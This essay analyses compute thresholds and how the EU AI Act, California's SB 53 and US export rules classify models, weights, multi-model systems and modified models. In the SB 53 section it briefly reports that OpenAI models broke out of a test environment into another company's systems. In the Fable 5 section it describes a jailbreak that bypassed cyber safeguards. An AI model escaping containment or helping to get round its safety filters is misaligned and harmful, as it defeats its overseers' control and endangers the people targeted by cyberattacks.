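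California's definition also has a gap, because it names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. If every figure in the table were ten times larger, the model would have used 9.7 × 10^25 operations without the synthetic data and 1.13 × 10^26 with it. A developer could argue that generating text with one model is not part of another model's "training run", and the statute doesn't clearly rule that out.

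Heim and Koessler would avoid most of these questions by counting only pre-training compute. They give three reasons. The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, so there is no comparable evidence for a combined total. The later stages used little compute, at most about 14% of the pre-training amount in the ordinary cases they knew of. Developers, often at different companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

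The second reason is weaker than it was. When the AI Act was drafted, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute and often go uncounted. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Counting only pre-training would leave out much of the work that seems to have caused the acceleration. The third reason still holds for fine-tuning by customers, but developers do their own reinforcement learning before release, and the compute it uses is no harder to add up than the compute used in pre-training.

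Heim and Koessler also thought that the exact method of counting was not critical, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the difference between 6.3 and 11.3 in the example equals about five months of growth, and a developer that stayed under the threshold on a technicality with one model would exceed it with the next. This is a fair answer as long as each new model is much larger than the last. If developers can make better models while staying at about the same size, the method of counting can matter for years.

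### A first filter and its critics

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler point out that compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies and applies to those that can afford to comply. They want regulators to use the threshold only to learn which models exist and to make developers study the risks. Regulators should then use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. Precautions that apply from the start should be removable if the tests show they are unnecessary.

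Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is too unreliable even for this. As Ansari quotes her, she thought that nobody could be sure how a model's compute relates to its risk, that the link was shifting fast, and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail". Some of the techniques that improve a model most add nothing to its training compute, so a regulator who relies on that total will miss them, and will miss more as the techniques spread.

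Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds and had misdescribed some of the rules that use them. A filter can miss a few cases and still be worth having, particularly if nothing else can be measured as early. They accepted that better algorithms weaken the link between a given amount of training compute and a given level of capability, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

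How much time legislatures have to amend a threshold depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many AI tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute it needs would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, after about 15 months, and legislatures often take longer than that to pass an amendment.

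The rate may not apply equally to all developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, the same technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such improvements, a small developer can't assume that a method proven on a frontier model will let it reach the same capability with a hundredth of the compute. This supports the case for thresholds with respect to small training runs, but it gives less support to a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a run of a few times 10^25 falls below that threshold and is still very large.

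Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in more companies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many covered models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the workload manageable but would exempt models more capable than those that first worried legislators. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move the threshold in each direction and hoped regulators would learn enough about the covered models to know which reasons were stronger.

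An early draft of SB 1047 was meant to avoid the choice. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A model that performed as well with fewer operations would therefore still have been covered. But its developer would have had to predict its performance before training it, which would have removed the main advantage of counting operations.

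### What Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of his company's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He proposed that each laboratory commit not to pass certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own chart. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the totals. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

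According to a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning, so they were not low because later stages had been left out. The same discussion quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a participant, noted that "most" allows for exceptions and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

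Nesov's reading is plausible, and it limits the legal conclusions one can draw. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer in California and has to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires the framework to cover only the developer's frontier models, which excludes any Claude model below the threshold. The law does not require Anthropic to apply the framework's precautions to such a model, even though it may be more capable than anything that existed when the legislature chose the threshold. Anthropic has commercial and reputational reasons to apply them anyway.

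It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers the model. The Act's threshold is 10^25, and a total under 10^26 may well exceed that. "Considerably less" could mean 5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, or 5 × 10^24, which is below it.

The disclosure also weakens an objection to Anthropic's draft bill. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November that 10^25 was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For most of the 2026 Claude models, the gap was less than tenfold. Sacks's other objection, that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, is stronger. The same progress will let start-ups afford 10^25 operations long before they have the legal staff to handle compliance.

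Pre-training loss would not clearly be a better basis for a legal threshold than a count of operations. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so it would have reflected gains that the count misses. But Kaplan warns that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to write code or solve scientific problems, depending on what their developers did after pre-training.

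### Spending compute on the answer

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They warn that these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes.

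Suppose a capability normally requires a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which every threshold covers. By the first estimate, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 could match it if its owner paid for 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer, and no threshold would cover that model. A company running a popular chatbot could not afford this. If an ordinary answer cost a tenth of a cent, each would now cost between 10 cents and a dollar, and the company would be answering millions of questions a day. Somebody who wanted only a few very good answers, such as how to exploit a flaw in one bank's software, might hardly notice the expense. The extra cost therefore discourages mass-market companies much more than determined attackers, who are closer to the threat the rules were written to address.

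*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute used for answers. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators consider this compute, but the total would be awkward to define. Serving customers 100 trillion tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice its pre-training compute, and most of that might go to low-risk requests such as recipes and homework. The compute used on a single hard question is more relevant to risk, but it depends on the user and can change after release, just as software improvements can raise a chip's useful performance after its sale.

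### Avoidance or progress

A model can fall below a threshold because its developer wanted to avoid the duties, or because training methods improved and the developer would have used them anyway. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warned that a threshold gives companies a reason to make models that fall under it but are no less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos call the techniques "loopholes", which also suggests deliberate avoidance, but they describe what developers could do and do not report that anyone has done it.

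So far the evidence points to progress. Nvidia, which was certainly designing around a rule, set the processing performance of its RTX 4090 D 2% below the limit. Developers avoiding the 10^26 threshold would have a similar reason to stop just short of it, because every operation they gave up would make their models less capable. Totals "considerably" below the threshold don't fit that pattern. Anthropic also had ample commercial reason to train efficiently, since doing so produces a better model for the same budget. And it drafted a bill to close the gap between 10^25 and 10^26, which a company exploiting that gap would be very unlikely to do.

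This evidence comes from one company, which chose what to disclose. A proper test for avoidance would check whether the compute totals of many models from several developers bunch below the thresholds. SB 53's duties are also fairly light, so the lack of avoidance under it is weak evidence of how developers would behave under a stricter law.

The difference between deliberate avoidance and algorithmic progress affects which remedy a regulator needs more than how urgently it needs one. A ban on structuring training to escape the law might deter deliberate avoidance, but it would not affect a developer that had found a better algorithm without breaking a rule or relabeling anything. In that case the compute threshold no longer represents what legislators meant it to, and only a new threshold or a different test can fix that.

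### The five conditions for models

Covered models face substantial duties in the EU and lighter ones in California, where coverage doesn't guarantee that the state will hear of a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to notify the state, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Coverage may soon matter more. A state report in November 2026 proposed mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, although it would also apply baseline standards to all AI companies, whatever their models' size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in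 putting SB 53 into practice.

Developers control the design almost completely. They decide how large a training run to start, how much to rely on synthetic data and how long the model may run on a question, and they also count the training compute themselves. They have many substitutes for a larger run, including heavier use of inference, reuse of existing models and more efficient training.

Models differ most from chips in what a company gives up to get below the threshold. Nvidia had to give up performance to escape the export rules, and the H20 lost 85% of the H100's. A developer that trains more efficiently gives up nothing and saves money. A developer can also get below the threshold by having the model produce longer answers, which is expensive for a mass-market product but cheap for someone with only a few questions. A threshold that was hard to escape in 2023 has therefore become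 easier to escape each year, although its wording hasn't changed.

Outsiders can't readily check the totals. A cloud company's billing records don't show which of a customer's experiments ended up in the finished model, and when a developer owns its data centres, no outside company has even those records. Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated from prices and chip speeds that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series each took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have made them frontier models in California. Afterwards, Nesov worked out how the true figure could be a quarter of that, partly by supposing that Anthropic had trained with 16-bit numbers, which chips process at half the speed of 8-bit ones. Nesov was well informed but had still put the models above the legal threshold when they were below it, and learned of the mistake only because Anthropic chose to publish.

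## How the law classifies model weights

A compute threshold selects models by size, but a rule must also specify what its duties attach to. A "model" might mean a file of weights, the program that runs the file, or the service that customers reach online. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and lawyers disagreed about which of these it had controlled. The framework that followed has not settled the matter. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

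### Program, data, information or machine part

Weights are hard to classify because they are a list of numbers that largely determines what a model does, as a program's code normally would. A fairly short program multiplies the user's input by the weights, layer after layer, and the same program can run a capable model or a useless one depending on which weights it loads. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this point in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), writing that a model without trained weights produces "meaningless outputs".

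Weights could be called a program because they largely determine what the computer does. They resemble object code, the version of a program that a processor executes and people can hardly read, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. But weights contain no instructions, which both Duncan's definition of a program and the US copyright statute require. Duncan's definition would therefore exclude them, and a judge who found it easy to call microcode a program under the statute would find it harder to call weights one.

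Weights could instead be classified as data, since another program reads them as it would read a tide table. But people want weights for what they can do, and hardly anyone reads them to learn facts. Still, if weights are information, free-speech law may protect their publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections.

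A third possibility is to classify weights as technical information, like a blueprint or a secret recipe. Like these, weights are expensive to work out and easy to copy, and a thief can use them to skip most of the work. Unlike a blueprint, though, weights are the finished product rather than instructions for making something else.

Finally, one could call weights a machine part, because the machine that answers questions doesn't exist until somebody loads them. NEC made the same argument about microcode. Unlike most parts, weights cost almost nothing to copy, so a developer can keep its own copy and still lose control of the model.

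### Commodities, software and technology

US export regulations sort controlled items into commodities, software and technology, and the letter in an entry's number shows the class. The "A" in the chip entry 3A090 marks equipment, "D" marks software and "E" marks technology. A commodity is any article that is neither software nor technology. The regulations define software as a collection of programs or "microprograms" in a tangible medium, so microcode counts as software. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the definition of technology includes the word "models", but that it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone used the word for AI models.

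The class affects what counts as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee there, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this rule excludes object code.

| If weights are | They resemble | Main difficulty | Does giving them to a foreign employee in the US count as an export? |
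|---|---|---|---|
| a program | object code | they contain no instructions | no |
| data | a table of numbers | people want them for what they do | only if they also count as technology |
| technical information | a secret recipe | they are already the product | yes |
| a machine part | a component | anyone can copy them | no, unless they leave the country |

BIS had already dealt with a similar problem in encryption. It licenses encryption software in the same way as encryption equipment because, it says, it controls the software for its "functional capacity", not its "informational value". The software entry also covers programs that perform or simulate the functions of listed equipment, so a company can't escape the controls just by moving a cipher from a chip into a program. The same reasoning would suit weights well, because people misuse a model by running it, but BIS put weights in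 a different class in January 2025.

### Entry 4E091

The 2025 rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced models. BIS called AI models "software programs" in its explanation but classified their weights as technology. The distinction is defensible because BIS was trying to control the part of a model that is hardest to reproduce. Rivals can often find a model's architecture in published papers or work it out, but training comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS also worried that anyone with the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards.

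The entry covered "any value learned during training" for a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence for every country, and BIS would presume refusal except for 18 listed allies and partners of the United States. Companies based in those 18 places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Classifying weights as technology also brought in the strict deemed-export rule for foreign employees, but BIS then removed most of its effect by exempting people who worked for companies headquartered in the US or the 18 listed places.

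BIS applied a rule written for factories to weights trained abroad. Under this rule, US controls can apply to a foreign product if a plant made it with certain American-controlled equipment. BIS treated AI chips and servers as "major components" of such a plant and the weights as its product. It thus classified weights as technology for export but treated them somewhat like manufactured goods to establish jurisdiction over them.

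BIS also counted training compute more strictly than California does. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished text written by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent writing that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text from its own larger model, which had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model's total would be at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the entry would cover it even though neither training run reached the threshold alone. Developers therefore had much less reason to use distillation to avoid the rule.

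The entry did not cover open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. BIS thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, and knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model worse than one available for download. This exclusion would have raised the effective threshold as open models improved.

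Developers could also let foreigners use a covered model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send questions to the model and receive answers. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while leaving their capabilities available abroad. The distinction is reasonable because a developer can monitor an API customer and cut off access, but permanently loses control of a copied file.

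BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation. The formal rescission did not come until November 2026, so lawyers writing in between variously described the rule as rescinded and as unenforced.

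### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter about the models. BIS uses these letters to tell individual companies privately that they now need a licence for something, and had often sent them to companies exporting chips to China. This one required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality.

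The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. David Sacks, who gave the government's side, said the jailbreak made a working cyber weapon possible. Both had a stake in the dispute, and the government had not published its evidence.

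On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users began to regain access on 1 July.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if the risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. Neither provision defines an AI model, and the letter simply named the two products.

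Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, set out three things that the government might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit the export rules best, because they are the actual item of technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API, so a control on weights would affect employees and hardly any users.
- **The output.** An answer that explains how to build a cyberattack tool could itself be technology, and the user plainly receives it. This reading would justify controls on some answers, and the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.
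- **Access to the running model.** This is what Anthropic had to cut off, but it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

The published text did not clarify much. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it controls the models themselves, because it names them and doesn't mention particular outputs. Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce had controlled an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code. The firm also notes that technology has to be necessary for some other controlled item, and that Commerce did not identify one.

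Most of the dispute is about access. The regulations cover the "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access does not count as a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the reply but not the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS had also advised repeatedly that remote use of software is not an export, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the agency power over such use.

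Commerce's best answer would probably be that distillation could give a foreign laboratory some of what the weights contain. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That reply is good for ordinary users but less convincing for a customer who is systematically copying the model. Concern about such customers would justify limits on bulk querying, but not a ban on foreign users asking even a single question.

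The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for software already widely available to the public. This defence would have been awkward because, if using Fable 5 doesn't reveal the model, Anthropic had not made the model public by letting people use it.

The choice of provision also looks strained. The military-intelligence rule covers particular users in particular countries, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada and a Chinese spy agency. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

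BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing is some evidence against the broad reading. The rule regulates the chips, but if BIS had been confident of the theory behind the June letter, it could have treated remote use as an export instead.

### Weights built into a chip

A chip normally reads a model's weights from memory, which limits how fast it can run the model. Building the weights into the circuits avoids this. Multiplying by a fixed number can also take less circuitry than multiplying by any number. To multiply by 5, for example, a circuit can shift a binary number two places to the left, which multiplies it by 4, and add the original. The start-up Taalas has announced a chip with built-in weights for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters whose weights Meta had published.

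Model weights fixed in a chip's circuits are the closest AI has come to microcode in read-only memory. In both cases the maker fixes a pattern during manufacture that determines what the machine does. The customer can't load another model into the circuits, just as the owner of an 8086 couldn't load another instruction set. Asking whether the weights are hardware or software leads to the same unhelpful answers as before, so it is better to go through the rules one at a time.

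Entry 3A090 can cover such a chip because the entry applies to chips designed for a single application. Suppose the chip has 8 billion weights, an area of 800 square millimetres and 8-bit arithmetic. It would perform about 16 billion operations per token. At a peak of 15,000 tokens per second, its total processing performance would be 1,920 and its performance density 2.4, which would put it outside the entry. At 20,000 tokens per second, the figures would be 2,560 and 3.2, and the lower class, 3A090.b, would cover the chip if the maker sold it for data centres. BIS would have good grounds to count a shift and an addition as a "multiply-accumulate", because the circuit still multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a total, though a maker might argue otherwise.

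The withdrawn weights entry would have been harder to apply. It excluded published weights such as Llama's. For a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the values in the silicon would still have been "learned during training", and BIS's definition did not depend on where they were stored. But the entry covered technology, and a finished chip is normally a commodity. An exporter could have argued that it was selling a machine, and that the machine revealed no more of its weights than an API does. BIS could have replied that a laboratory might dissolve the chip layer by layer and read the weights from the pattern.

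The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and its preamble lists a "physical copy" among the possible ways, so a model built into a chip still counts as a model. California's definition depends on training compute, so the storage medium doesn't matter there either. However, the duties in California fall on the company that trained the model, not on a chipmaker that bought the weights.

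| Rule | Chip with a small open model | Chip with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| US chip entry 3A090 | covered if fast enough | covered if fast enough |
| US weights entry 4E091 (withdrawn) | not covered | arguable |
| EU AI Act | a general-purpose model, below the systemic-risk threshold | a general-purpose model presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | not covered | a frontier model |

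A slow chip with a small open model falls outside both US entries, which seems right. The gap concerns powerful closed models. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 50 chips holding 8 billion each, and a maker could keep every chip below the limits in 3A090. With 4E091 gone, no general US export entry would then target either the chips or the weights in them. Even under 4E091, the maker could have asked whether a fiftieth of a model's parameters counted as the model's parameters.

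The reasons for the two controls also apply poorly to these chips. BIS restricts AI chips partly because buyers can train new models on them, but circuits that hold a finished model can't be used to train a new one. It wanted to restrict weights because a thief could send copies around the world instantly, but chips have to be physically shipped. Once the chip is sold, however, the seller can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The subtitle to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) makes a similar point about published weights and adds that export controls can work only at the right "chokepoints". For weights in silicon, the obvious chokepoint is the factory, because few companies can manufacture advanced chips.

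### Where the model ends and the system begins

Customers rarely use model weights on their own. A developer usually adds a prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The developer may also add tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Some products also include adapters, small sets of extra weights for a particular task, or a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models.

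These additions can matter as much to safety as the weights do. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* describes the feared jailbreak as a way to bypass Fable 5's safety filters and reach the abilities of an underlying model, Mythos 5. If that is accurate, the government was alarmed by a fault in the filters around the model but applied its order to the model itself.

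The AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. Under the preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The Act defines general-purpose models but not AI models in general. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality", perform many different tasks competently and be suitable for building into other products.

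The distinction works well for a simple chatbot because each company has duties for the part it knows best. The company that trains the model has to document it and, if the model is above the threshold, assess its systemic risks. A company that builds a recruitment service on the model is responsible for how the service treats applicants.

California's SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out how to generate outputs, which is much closer to the EU's definition of a system than to its definition of a model. A lawyer could therefore argue that a model under SB 53 includes its router and filters, which EU lawyers would normally treat as additions to the model. This makes no practical difference for most products, because both laws count training compute and a filter takes very little to train, but it matters more when a product contains several models.

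### A product made of several models

Suppose a company offers one assistant that can handle tasks such as writing software, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. A router passes requests to six models, but customers see a single text box and don't know which model replies. The company could build the product in at least three ways, with the following training totals in units of 10^24 operations. The EU's threshold is 10 of these units.

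| Design | Largest single model | Everything together |
|---|---|---|
| One model with six groups of parameters and a built-in router, all trained together | 24 | 24 |
| Six models trained separately (4 each) | 4 | 24 |
| One shared base (5), then six copies each trained further (1.5 each) | 6.5 | 14 |

The first design, which developers call a mixture of experts, is a common way to build a large model. It is plainly one model, and the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The second took the same total compute, but none of its models is above the threshold. It is, on the natural reading of the Act, a general-purpose AI system that contains six smaller models, so the presumption does not apply. The third also stays below the threshold if the company counts each copy separately, even if every count includes the shared base.

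The requirement of generality might create another gap. A model that only analyses contracts may not be general enough to count as a general-purpose model. If all six models are that narrow, the product has significant generality but none of its models does. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply to none of them, and the duties for systems depend mostly on how people use the product. But a model that can write fluent text on one subject can usually write about others, so a company would find it hard to argue that six language models are all this narrow.

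A regulator could respond by adding up the compute of every model in the product. That would cover the second and third designs, but it would also cover a website that lets customers choose among 50 small, harmless models from different companies. A better test might be whether the models depend on one another. Training the parts together is good evidence that they form one model. So is a router that splits a single problem among several of them and combines the results. If each model would work just as well without the others, there is less reason to add their compute together. This test would take judgment in borderline cases, as "essential to run the hardware" did in 1969, but the company selling the product would not make the final decision.

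Splitting a model up also has a drawback, because each of the six separate models has had only a sixth of the training. A hard question about the medical evidence in a contract dispute may need knowledge that no single model contains. If the combined product is clearly less capable than one large model, the threshold works roughly as legislators intended. The concern is that a good router, shared tools and several attempts at each question could make up much of the difference.

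### The five conditions for weights and systems

The first condition, that something depends on the class, is met in the EU, where a model above the threshold has duties that a collection of smaller models avoids. In the United States, little now depends on whether weights are technology or software, because BIS has withdrawn the entry that controlled them. The June order showed that the consequences can still be very large. But the government named the products in that order, so Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties if it had tried to escape it by slightly redesigning or renaming them. Anthropic controlled the design but not the definition, the reverse of IBM's position in 1969.

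Developers have a good deal of control over how general rules classify their products. They can offer a model through an API instead of sending the weights abroad, build it into chips, or divide a product among several models. API access adds almost no expense, since most developers already sell their models that way, and it keeps the weights at home, as BIS intended. Building a model into a chip is slow and prevents updates, so hardly anyone would do it just to change the model's legal class. Publishing the weights would have taken a model out of 4E091, but would also have spread it further than any licensed export. BIS was relying on commercial self-interest to prevent this, because a company that publishes its best model gives away much of what it sells.

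Outsiders can tell fairly easily whether a developer has published its weights, and a customs officer can find a chip, but neither can see how many models are behind a chat window or whether the developer trained them together. The developer can also change that arrangement overnight without customers noticing, so a regulator applying the EU's distinction to a product like the six-model assistant will need access to the developer's training records.

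## When a modified model counts as a new one

In the example of an assistant built from six copies of a shared base, one company did all the training, but more often one company trains a model and others modify it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. No regulator would want to examine all of them, but a company could modify a model to produce a powerful one that no law covers. Legislators therefore have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, whose computing counts towards its total, and which company is responsible for it.

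### How developers make one model from another

Full fine-tuning adjusts a copy of all the parent's weights. An adapter can achieve much the same effect by leaving those weights unchanged and adding a small set of new ones, often less than 1% as many, that alter the parent's calculations as it runs. The developer can distribute the adapter as a separate file, but it works only with the parent. Further pre-training starts from all the parent's weights, as full fine-tuning does, but uses far more text, for example to teach the model a new language.

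Distillation doesn't copy any weights, so the new model can have a different architecture, and anyone who can query the parent can collect its answers as training material. Merging averages the weights of two or more models, and generally works only if they share an architecture and descend from a common ancestor. Expansion puts the parent's weights into part of a larger model, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Compression makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or by removing weights that contribute little (pruning).

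The table applies these methods to the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, whose pre-training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Method | What passes from the parent | Operations | Share of the parent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | all weights, adjusted | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Adapter trained on the same text | all weights, unchanged | about 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
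| Further pre-training on 5 trillion tokens | all weights, adjusted | 2.1 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Distillation into an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens written by the parent | outputs only | 1.9 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Merging two fine-tuned versions | an average of both sets of weights | about 3 × 10^11 | practically none |
| Expansion to 140 billion parameters, then training on 5 trillion tokens | all weights, as part of a larger set | 4.2 × 10^24 | 67% |
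| Quantisation from 16 bits to 4 | all weights, rounded | very few | practically none |

Developers often fine-tune one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models made by fine-tuning Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers from its larger model R1. Each of the six started with the weights of a Llama or Qwen model and took much of its behaviour from R1.

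### The EU's one-third test

The preamble to the EU's AI Act recognises that a company can modify a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

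If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it compares the compute it used for the modification with a fixed threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other models, it is a third of 10^23, where 10^23 is the level above which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose.

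The European Commission chose a proportion because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one. If the parent was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier reaches the limit at about 5 trillion more, regardless of parameter count. Very few modifications are that large. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and in the guidelines it calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

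A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its changes and the data it used. If the parent model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the modifier must notify it and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This implies that it expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

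The test does not apply to a provider's changes to its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the final guidelines treat these changes as part of the same model's life, which begins with the large pre-training run, and "never a new model". A provider therefore can't escape its duties by fine-tuning and renaming a model, but it may gain from calling a release an update. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to a model's whole life. A company that releases a much better product in 2026 can claim the extra time if it built the product on the pre-training run behind a model it was already selling in early 2025, but a competitor that starts a new run can't.

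The one-third test also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the modifier does not become a provider. The original company's own model is still below the threshold. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only an indicator.

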